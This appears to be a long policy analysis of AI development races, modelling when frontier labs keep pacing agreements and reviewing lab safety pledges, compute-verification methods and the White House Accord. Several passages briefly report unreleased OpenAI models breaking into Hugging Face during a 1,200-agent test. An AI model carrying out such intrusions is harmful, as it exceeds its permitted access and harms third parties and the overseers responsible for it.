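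Suppose that one non-adopter would void the whole benefit, that adopting costs a developer 3, and that staying out while others adopt gains it 5. A developer that values the commitment at 10 adopts. One that thinks the danger is half as great values it at 5, which is less than the 8 it would get by staying out (the 3 saved plus the 5 gained), so it refuses. For accidents, a lower estimate of the danger also reduces the voided share, as the earlier calculations showed, so a sceptical company has two reasons to refuse. By contrast, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that a high enough risk can make restraint self-interested, even though each company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

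### What can reduce the stay-out gain

With a benefit of 10, a cost of 3 and a voided share of 0.21, a developer adopts only if the stay-out gain is −0.9 or lower. Staying out must leave it worse off even before it counts the lost protection. If it would gain 5 from its rivals' restraint, the other consequences of refusing must reduce its payoff by at least 5.9.

Companies could start by making it less valuable to win the AI race. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, developers would promise to donate a large share of any extraordinary profits from AI to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model. The promise takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no developer gives up profits while a rival keeps its own.

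In the example with five teams and an enmity of 1, suppose a company values a donated dollar at 60% of a dollar it keeps. The formulas imply that a pledge to donate 87% of the windfall would lead every team to choose full safety. Each company's expected payoff would rise from 0.04 to 0.55, because winning would no longer be likely to end in disaster. But the result depends on companies caring about the causes they support. If a donated dollar is worth nothing to them, the pledge doesn't change their behaviour. Bova and colleagues also acknowledge that the winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

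Liability makes a careless developer pay for the harm it does to others. Han and colleagues conclude that holding unsafe developers responsible would limit unsafe behaviour, at least when the final prize is far away. Liability probably suits limited accidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, better than catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns and a catastrophe may leave no working court to order payment.

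An unsafe developer can lose its customers sooner. In Han and colleagues' model of a long race, others may discover its unsafe practices in any round. Nobody then uses its product, and a safe rival takes the whole market. Two competing companies share a market worth 4 per round, and safety costs 1. The table shows how high the risk of disaster must be before imitation favours safe development.

| Chance of discovery in each round | Risk of disaster above which safety spreads |
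|---|---|
| 0% | 64% |
| 30% | 34% |
| 50% | 0% |

If unsafe development has a 50% chance of being discovered, companies do better by being safe, even if unsafe development never causes a disaster. This incentive depends on customers who can see what a developer is doing and care enough to leave, so outside audits could strengthen it. The incentive would do less to support a slowdown, because most customers want better models and may reward the company that keeps going.

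The heads of the leading labs endorsed pacing while the threat of regulation was prominent. Berkowitz suggests that restraint may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others, and mentions Senator Bernie Sanders' push to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. A developer that expects such a law has less to gain from racing ahead, because it may soon lose its lead.

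But avoiding a harsh law is a public good for the industry. If four companies' restraint satisfies Congress, the fifth avoids the law too. The threat of a law therefore gives a company a strong reason to join only if one refusal would bring about the law, or if officials would single out the company that refused.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to have rules written in their own favour. A refusal would be weak evidence of that, because even a company that sincerely wanted a common rule would decline to go first. In the five-developer example, a company gains 7 if everyone adopts. If it adopts alone, it gives up 3 for protection worth about 1.9, and may lose customers too.

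## Detection and the threat to resume racing

A lapse clause protects the companies that keep an agreement and also limits what a rival can gain by breaking it. A developer that secretly breaks the agreement gets the stay-out gain only until the others find out. The time they take to find out is the detection lag.

### How long a breach pays

Suppose the payoffs in the earlier example are monthly and the agreement lasts 24 months. Each developer gets 7 a month while everyone complies and 0 while everyone races. A developer that secretly races still gets protection worth 7.9, because its breach voids only 21% of a benefit of 10. It also gains 5 from its rivals' restraint, for a total of 12.9 a month until the others find out.

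| What the developer does | Total over 24 months |
|---|---|
| Complies throughout | 168 |
| Breaches from the start, no lapse clause | 310 |
| Breaches from the start, rivals notice after 3 months | 39 |
| Breaches from the start, rivals notice after 12 months | 155 |
| Breaches from the start, rivals notice after 15 months | 194 |

With the clause, breaching from the start pays only if the others take more than 13 months to notice.

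A fixed end date weakens the threat. With a three-month lag, a developer that breaches five months before the end gets 39 instead of 35, because it loses the others' restraint for only the last two months. Rivals who foresee this have a reason to breach a little earlier, and the agreement can unravel back to its first month. An open-ended agreement avoids this problem, unless the developers expect the race to finish soon.

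The table also understates the temptation to race, because it counts no gains after the day of discovery. A developer that has raced for a year keeps its better models afterwards.

### Whether the others would carry out the threat

Resuming a race endangers the developers that resume it, so a company that discovers a breach might prefer to keep holding back. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out when restarting is worthwhile for two countries that have paused AI development. A country that catches its rival cheating can restart and recover its share of the strategic control that advanced AI would bring. But it must then pay for development, and a race between two countries is more dangerous than one country advancing alone.

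In Gan's illustration, a country values survival at 1 and full control at another 4, and it would expect to get half the value of control, or 2, in a race. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if only the rival advances and 40% if both do. Restarting therefore gives the country a 60% chance of surviving with control worth 2, an expected gain of 1.2. Restarting also costs 0.6 more than waiting, and the added risk of catastrophe reduces the expected value of survival by 0.2. The gain exceeds these losses, which total 0.8, so the country restarts and its threat is credible.

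If the other figures stay the same and the chance of catastrophe in a two-country race exceeds 53%, the country would rather wait than resume racing. Its rival could then cheat without punishment, and better monitoring wouldn't help. Greater danger gives both countries more reason to want an agreement, but it can also remove the threat that enforces it.

Gan's own scenario has this problem because an immediate race would carry an 80% chance of catastrophe. The threat to resume racing becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research during the pause have made a race less dangerous. At Gan's baseline monitoring cost, the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4.

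### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic about how high risk affects cooperation. Their model has two firms that care only about profit and can change speed at any time.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A₁, A₂ | The two firms' capabilities |
| a | A firm's development speed, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) |
| X | The safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with |
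| g | The speed at which X rises, between 0 and 1 |
| D | How far the more capable firm is above X |
| λ | The hazard, or rate at which disaster strikes, when D is above 0 |
| α | How strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit |
| β | How strongly its rival's capability lowers its profit |
| r | The discount rate, or how much less a firm values later profits |

Firm 1 earns profit at the rate e^(αA₁ − βA₂), and firm 2's profit has the same form. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. A disaster can occur only while the leading firm is above the safety threshold, and the hazard may rise with its distance above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. In this model, pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed g, the fastest safe course.

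Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as an effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise. The table shows which outcomes are possible when two firms both start at the threshold and respond only to current capabilities and safety.

| Effective hazard | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
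| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The cutoffs depend on how the hazard compares with the extra growth from racing. Racing is faster than pacing by 1 − g. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), net of the damage they do to each other. When the hazard is smaller than this difference, each firm prefers a race to permanent pacing.

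A firm that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress hurts it whether or not it slows down. When the hazard exceeds this amount, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between the two cutoffs, the firms are in an assurance game.

### Why the leader refuses to slow down alone

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is 1/2 and r is 3. The cutoffs are then 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs, so both racing and pacing are possible.

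For two firms level on the threshold, the value of each course per unit of current profit is

pacing forever: 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β)) = 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.4

racing forever: 1 ÷ (r − (α − β) + 0.9) = 1 ÷ 2.9 = 0.3448

Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this alone. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.20, exactly at the threshold, and its rival has 0.10. If the leader slows to the safe speed of 1/2 while the rival races at 1, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then, the leader's progress raises its profit as fast as the rival's progress lowers it. The leader's discounted profit over this period is 0.1504.

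If the rival keeps racing, the leader resumes racing too. Racing from that point is worth 0.3448, or 0.1892 after discounting for the delay. The slowdown has briefly postponed the danger, but the leader has lost its lead. The leader's total payoff is 0.1504 + 0.1892 = 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start.

If the rival paces after catching up, the same slowdown is worth 0.3699. The leader risks losing 1.5% to gain 7%, so it should try slowing down if the chance that the rival will join it is at least 17%. A public promise from the rival could be enough to persuade the leader to slow down, even if the leader doubts the promise.

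### What holds the firms to a safe pace

When the hazard is between the cutoffs, the firms can sustain pacing with the equivalent of a strict lapse clause, under which both race forever after any departure. Fudenberg and Koh show that this works if pacing is worth at least as much as racing and the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff.

A milder response, in which a firm that falls behind races until it catches up, also works over the middle range. The leader can choose to wait, and both firms then return to the safe pace. A breach need not end an agreement permanently, but the firms have to act early. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, two firms that are level with each other and have raced past it for more than 0.12 units of time would rather keep racing than wait for safety to catch up.

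The threat to race is credible in this model because only the leading firm's capability creates danger. After a secret breach, the cheating firm is ahead, so the other firm can race behind it without adding to the risk. This may not apply to real developers, since each one that races can have an accident of its own, as in the earlier five-developer example. Gan's model, in which a second racer adds to the danger, seems closer to the truth here, and it makes the threat to retaliate less credible.

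### The longest lag that still sustains pacing

In the basic model, firms see each other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm keep a new AI model internal for a fixed time, L. The AI model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only after that delay.

A firm can now race in secret for a time L before the other responds. By then it has built a lead of (1 − g)L, which a rival with the same top speed can't close. The firm therefore earns more for as long as both survive, and a longer lag increases this advantage.

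The effect of a lag depends on the effective hazard. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag. At or above the upper cutoff, pacing can last with any lag, because a firm does best to pace if its rival does, even without the threat of retaliation. Between the cutoffs, provided the hazard always stays below the upper one, there is a longest lag at which pacing can last, which Fudenberg and Koh call L*.

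For a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other figures above, their formula for the value of a secret race comes to

0.4167 − 0.0718 × e^(−2.4L)

With no lag, this equals 0.3448, the value of an open race. It rises with L and passes 0.4, the value of pacing, when L is 0.61. The table gives the same calculation for other hazards.

| Constant hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
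|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

The units of time are abstract, but if racing together doubled both firms' profits every year, a lag of 0.61 would be about ten and a half months. The firms in this example are extremely impatient (r = 3). If r is 1.2, the longest lag rises to 1.93, or about 33 months, because more patient firms care more about the race that would follow discovery. Neither figure is an estimate for real companies.

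Even a short detection lag doesn't guarantee restraint, because racing together remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag. The firms still have to trust each other enough to start pacing.

The model also leaves out any harm from unreleased systems. According to the American think tank IFP, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased. Including this harm would make a secret race less attractive, since the cheating firm would face the risk before it earned any money. But it would also mean that the model's safe pace is too fast, because each firm's internal models are already above the threshold.

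### Why the permissible lag can shrink

An inspection schedule that is fast enough at the start of a pause may become too slow. In Gan's model of two countries, the follower begins six months behind the leader but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stood still, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes.

During a pause, both countries continue to acquire computing power, so a secret programme that starts later can move faster, even though the visible gap in capability hasn't changed. The time needed to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. If inspectors take ten months to find a secret programme, they will find one that starts with the pause before it catches up, but not one that starts a year later.

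Detection can deter cheating without being certain. In Gan's example, complying is worth 2.5 to a country, cheating successfully is worth 3.2, and cheating but being discovered in time is worth 1.0. A 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating no better than complying, though a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

As the response time shrinks, the countries must pay for more intensive monitoring to keep the same chance of discovery. After 18.9 months, monitoring would cost more than they gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the agreement last until month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from ever beginning. If a country needs two months to resume development after an alarm, the limit falls from 18.9 months to 10.9.

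Close rivals have less time. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, relies on its own research and is six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The leading American companies probably resemble this case more than Gan's main one, since several have models near the frontier. But the companies may find it easier to inspect one another than two hostile governments would.

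### When faster news makes cooperation harder

Companies also need to learn when a rival has stopped racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each stop development permanently. Each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. The firm that stops first loses ground during the delay and remains exposed to disaster, because its rival is still advancing. In one example, if the news takes more than 15 units of time on average to arrive, racing forever is an equilibrium and disaster is certain.

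Faster news usually helps, but it can also encourage each firm to wait for the other. Suppose each firm thinks there is only a 10% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. The table applies the paper's formulas to its illustrative figures.

| Average delay before news of a stop arrives | What happens between two willing firms |
|---|---|
| 2 | Stopping together at once is possible |
| 1.25 | Both race until disaster |
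| Below 0.83 | Stopping first pays |

At a delay of 1.25, a firm loses less by waiting for confirmation, so it would rather wait than stop on trust. If both firms do this, neither stops. At delays below 0.83, the rival responds quickly enough to make stopping first worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make matters worse for companies that have little trust in one another. A contract that binds them to stop on the same date would remove the temptation to wait.

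### A third firm and a safety threshold that can move

An agreement with a lapse clause becomes more fragile as more firms join. If each firm independently has a 5% chance of breaching in a given year, an agreement between two firms has a 90% chance of surviving the year, but one among five has only a 77% chance.

Retaliation also becomes more dangerous. In the earlier accident example, one non-adopter raises the chance of disaster from 1.0% to 2.8%. If the other four companies responded by dropping their safeguards, it would rise to 9.6%. Their response would add almost four times as much risk as the breach did, and most of the total risk would come from companies that had kept their word.

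Larger groups can still cooperate if each firm can see what the others are doing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh note that their result for firms with perfect information extends to any number of firms. Each firm that stops knows that the others will see this and stop in turn, until the last one has no reason to continue. This reasoning requires firms to see each other stop immediately, which real developers can't do.

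*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also makes the major simplification that safety progresses at a fixed speed. With α at 2, β at 1 and a constant hazard of 0.9, racing is the only outcome if that speed is below 0.1. From 0.1 to 0.55, both racing and pacing are possible. Above 0.55, pacing can be sustained without the threat to resume racing.

Developers can affect that speed. A company that slows its capability research can give the spare computing power to safety research, so pacing might help create the conditions it needs to last. Gan finds a similar benefit when an agreement also commits both countries to equal safety research. In one illustration, the agreement then lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. Neither model covers companies that disagree about where the safety threshold is. One company might believe it is pacing safely while its rival thinks the company is breaking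 the agreement.

Fudenberg and Koh also leave out development costs and any concern developers have for the harm a disaster would do to other people. Both omissions make racing look more attractive than it would be to a company that has large computing bills or cares about that harm.

### Measuring a slowdown

Inspectors could verify a slowdown by tracking what companies do with their computers. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that developers regularly report how much computing power they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, with outside auditors checking the reports. Lifland argues that almost any limit on research needs this, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on computers that nobody monitors. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies could also reveal progress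 before release.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which a developer cuts capability research from 66% of its computing power to 20%. They concede that basic disclosures would be too unreliable to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. They think further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%.

Whether such an error is tolerable depends on the agreement. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power. A company allowed to use 20% of its computing power that secretly used 26% would then advance only 14% faster than permitted. During a complete pause, however, secretly using 6% would let it advance at about 35% of the speed it could reach with 50%. A cap on research may therefore be easier to police than a total ban.

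Some methods measure the hardware directly. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current drawn by a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI systems. After learning the pattern of permitted work, a monitor detected all 188 episodes in which the operator had mixed forbidden training with it, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a single chip would produce about 1,000 false alarms a year, so a sensible agreement could not lapse automatically when an alarm sounded. Someone would have to investigate first, which would probably account for most of the detection lag. The monitor may also miss secret training if the operator was already doing it while the monitor was learning what permitted work looks like.

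In August 2026, IFP reported that no technology for verifying computing use was mature. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide were working on the problem, and most of the promising ideas had no working prototype. These ideas included meters in data centres, secure mechanisms inside chips, rerunning a sample of a company's computations, and AI inspectors that would examine confidential records, report only whether a breach had occurred, and then lose their memory of the records.

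None of these methods can check a data centre that inspectors don't know about. IFP therefore wants intelligence agencies to look for undeclared computing power abroad. It considers an agreement among American companies easier to enforce, since the threat of legal action may be enough without new technology.

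## What developers' pledges say about rivals that do not comply

The threat to resume racing is much clearer in these models than in companies' published pledges. A lapse clause would put the threat in writing, but none of the main safety pledges that frontier developers had made by late 2026 appears to contain one. Companies mention rivals mostly in policies they wrote individually.

An unconditional pledge binds a developer whatever its rivals do. A competitor clause lets a developer change its own promise because of a rival's conduct, and the developer usually decides for itself whether a rival has triggered the clause. It releases only the developer that wrote it, whereas a lapse clause frees every party to a joint agreement. A conditional offer is a promise to make a sacrifice, such as slowing down, once others do the same.

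### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets rules for models that could contribute to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The rules cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches High capability in one of these areas must have adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the higher Critical level must also have them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

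Most of these promises are unconditional. The main exception is a section on marginal risk, which applies if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argues that such a system could greatly increase the danger to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce that danger. OpenAI could then adjust the safeguards it requires in the same area, but only if it can "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

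The condition on overall risk roughly tests for a veto by fact. In the earlier example of accidents at five developers, one non-adopter leaves a 2.8% chance of disaster. If one of the four adopters then dropped its safeguards, the chance would rise to 4.5%, and OpenAI would struggle to call that increase insignificant. The condition is easier to meet for misuse, because a company achieves little by refusing a request that a rival's equally capable model will answer, but it is still demanding. In the example with 100 would-be criminals, 30 of those whom safeguards would stop could not use the non-adopter's model but might be able to use a second unprotected one.

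A rival's carelessness can also influence OpenAI's judgment of its own safeguards without the clause. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, considers the baseline risk from other developers' models when it decides whether safeguards are good enough. This part of the framework doesn't require a public acknowledgement or safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's advice, with oversight from a board committee, and no outsider has to agree that a rival has changed the situation.

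OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarises the clause by saying that the company "may adjust" its requirements, so a rival's release permits a change but doesn't require one. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, while publishing a separate document on how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. A competitor clause can't release a company from the law, so it matters only for precautions that go beyond legal requirements.

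In its 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind similarly said that certain precautions would be much less valuable to society unless every developer of comparably capable models took them. It therefore presented them as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on what others did. This is looser than OpenAI's clause, which requires evidence about a particular rival.

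### How one exception could lead to another

Suppose four companies have a competitor clause like OpenAI's and safeguards that score 90 out of 100, and a fifth releases an equally capable model with safeguards that score 40. If the clause required the four only to stay more protective than the fifth, each could cut its safeguards to 41. If the fifth then fell to 20, the others could drop to 21. The clause would make safety close to a weakest-link good, even if the hazard itself was not of that kind.

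OpenAI's condition on overall risk should prevent this, but it could fail if the risk rises in a series of small steps. Suppose the chance of disaster starts at 1.0% and each of the four companies considers an increase of a fifth too small to be meaningful. The first company relaxes its safeguards and raises the chance to 1.2%. The second treats 1.2% as the baseline and raises it to about 1.4%. After all four have acted, the chance has more than doubled to 2.1%, although none of them has broken its own policy. Companies could avoid this by comparing the risk after each change with the risk before the first one.

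A company that publicly acknowledges using the clause risks criticism from customers and governments, which should make it reluctant to use it. But the announcement also gives rivals the evidence they need to invoke their own clauses. A developer whose policy sets no minimum safeguards could then weaken its safeguards further than the company it was copying.

### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

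Anthropic's main promise used to be unconditional. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment, made in September 2023, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place in time.

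Anthropic withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic explains that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

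This argument treats a pause as nearly a weakest-link good. Whether that is right depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose a careful developer has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and each of its two careless rivals has a 30% chance.

| Who can cause the disaster | All three continue | The careful developer pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first to build a very powerful AI, with each equally likely to be first | 22% | 30% |
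| Every developer, independently | 53% | 51% |

A pause by the careful developer makes the world more dangerous if only the winner of the race matters, as Anthropic fears, but helps slightly if every developer can cause a disaster on its own. Both rows leave out the safety research that the careful developer would have to give up and any slowdown by its rivals. In Gan's model of three labs, the other two slowed down somewhat when one held back.

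Anthropic changed its pledge in anticipation of careless rivals, acknowledging that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", whereas OpenAI's clause applies only once a rival has acted. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

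In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken a promise. Some concluded that AI companies' safety commitments were worth nothing, and thezvi asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. A loss of trust affects even companies that want an agreement. In the earlier five-player game, a fall in confidence from 80% to 70% ended cooperation, and a public reversal could lower confidence by that much.

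Some of Anthropic's promises are still unconditional. It says it will maintain or strengthen its existing protections against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons, including filters on the model's answers and controls on who can bypass them. It also promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months. Its safety roadmap is weaker, because Anthropic calls the goals in it public targets and "not hard commitments".

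Anthropic's recommendations on securing model weights become stricter when a developer does not take part in shared safety commitments. Anthropic advises developers of the most capable models to protect their weights against the strongest plausible attackers that are not part of a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside the regime would not need to guard against theft by one another, but a capable developer that stayed out might oblige them to spend more on security.

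### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) lists three promises that depend on competitors.

| Situation | Evidence that Anthropic needs | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
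| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that all competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To match or exceed their risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

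The two promises to delay apply only to highly capable models. Anthropic would consider its models to have reached this level if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed and automated research was plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling is a demanding test, because if the effective scale of AI models normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow eighty-onefold in the same time.

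Of all the promises in these policies, the one about careful competitors comes closest to depending on everyone's compliance. If four competitors have highly capable models and each has an independent 90% chance of providing strong evidence of its safety, the chance that all four do so is 66%. At 80% each, it is 41%. If even one fails to provide that evidence, Anthropic no longer has to match the other three. Because that competitor also has a highly capable model, Anthropic can't claim to be alone in the lead, so neither promise to delay applies.

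Anthropic could still pause in that situation. Since April, its policy has made clear that the company may pause in circumstances the appendix does not cover, and Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. But this statement of intent leaves the decision to Anthropic, in the case where pausing would probably hurt it most.

If two companies both promised to match careful competitors, they would have to stay careful if both already were, but if neither were, each could wait for the other to go first. This is the assurance game again, where the stable outcomes are that both companies are careful or that neither is. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. Shared testing could provide some of that information.

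In February, Anthropic's definition of a highly capable model covered any that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In July, Anthropic added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI made research much faster but other factors offset the gain and left the overall pace unchanged. Two months later, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The threshold is meant to capture this kind of change, but Anthropic decides whether the change is large enough.

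Anthropic can also rewrite the whole policy. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. The company must publish a new version by the date it takes effect. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but does not judge whether the resulting decisions were safe. California's Act holds the largest developers to the safety frameworks they publish, but lets them change those frameworks if they publish the changes and the reasons for them.

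### Offers to slow down

Outside its formal policy, Anthropic has also discussed slowing down. In June 2026, its Anthropic Institute said it would expect the company to pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. A single developer that kept racing could prevent that condition from being met. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July came from employees, so it did not bind any company.

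In his September essay, Amodei pledges that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators, whatever its rivals do, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments, including any later promise about pace. His pledge on limiting the speed of AI progress is conditional. It depends on coordination among companies in democratic countries, with government support for forms of coordination that are legally difficult. Amodei also wants democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The steps need not happen in that order.

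Amodei says that pacing means companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Companies would not have to halt training. He believes that if slowing down gained even a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and developers used that time for safety research, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

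Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly endorsed a slower pace. Other companies can rely on such statements only if they know how slow the pace would be, who must join and how anyone would check compliance. The evaluators could do some of the checking, but no one had yet defined the pace, so a company could publicly support pacing and keep its existing schedule without breaking its word.

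*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, shifted the emphasis towards legislation. It proposed requirements for risk assessment, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, along with a general policy of pacing and speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely. The essay describes several steps towards this framework that Anthropic has taken voluntarily and hopes to formalise. A law would remove the need for each company to wait for the others, at least within one country.

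The November essay also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The June statement about a verified pause therefore seems unlikely to be used soon. However, Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. This promise depends on the company's own judgement of the technology and includes no exception for careless rivals.

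One reason Amodei gives for acting without waiting for others is that good practices spread. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do so, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei sees similar effects among customers and in the media, and argues that these pressures can counteract the race to cut corners.

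OpenAI, a rival, provides some evidence for this. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, it says that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Altman's promise to admit evaluators also followed Amodei's. But these practices demand little of a developer compared with a slowdown. In the earlier payoff calculation, a developer adopts an undemanding safeguard even when omitting it would void only a small part of the benefit, so these examples can't show that rivals would copy a demanding one.

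### Pledges that companies have made together

Three joint texts cover many of the same companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risk. Each also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risk it could not keep below those thresholds. The European Union's code of practice of July 2025 helps developers of general-purpose AI show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The White House Accord followed on 29 September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

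| | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu | More than two dozen, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI; xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
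| Notable absentees | DeepSeek and Moonshot | Meta and the leading Chinese developers | Amazon, Microsoft, and all Chinese and European developers |
| Enforcement | None | Fines under the AI Act | None announced |
| Effect of one absence on the others | No release | No release | No release among the reported terms |

The Seoul promise not to build a model that is too dangerous has no exception for careless competitors. OpenAI's competitor clause and Anthropic's new policy are hard to reconcile with it. The conflict may be only partial, because each company sets its own thresholds and can redefine what it considers intolerable.

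The EU code depends least on who signs, because the AI Act also binds companies that refuse. Meta, which refused, must demonstrate its compliance another way. Musk's xAI accepted the chapter on the most serious risks but not those on transparency and copyright. If a signatory withdrew from the code, the law would still apply to it and to everyone else, so a lapse clause would be largely pointless.

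The White House Accord imposes no new legal requirements. Mascellino reports that the two-page text allows for later laws that would make its measures compulsory, but that the companies committed to them whether or not such laws follow. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as a start. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes part of its terms as telling companies to police themselves.

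The accord's four layers of control work inside each company, so most of the protection against accidents would survive if one signatory dropped out. A developer outside the accord, such as Moonshot, could undo more of the protection against misuse, but a lapse clause would only add more unprotected models. A lapse clause would be most useful in an agreement to limit speed, which the accord does not attempt.

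### Compliance so far

Anyone can easily check whether companies have published the frameworks they promised in Seoul. In 2025, the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with published policies, and twenty had signed the Seoul commitments by then. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft by the February 2025 deadline but missed its own target for the final version by about three months. These failures did not release the other signatories from their commitments, and several of them had published policies before the deadline.

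Compliance with the policies themselves is harder to judge. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the break-in at Hugging Face. Executives had reportedly called for faster testing, which took place without adequate security checks. OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards against misaligned behaviour during large-scale internal deployment of models with High hacking ability. Whether OpenAI broke that rule depends partly on whether a test with 1,200 agents counts as such a deployment.

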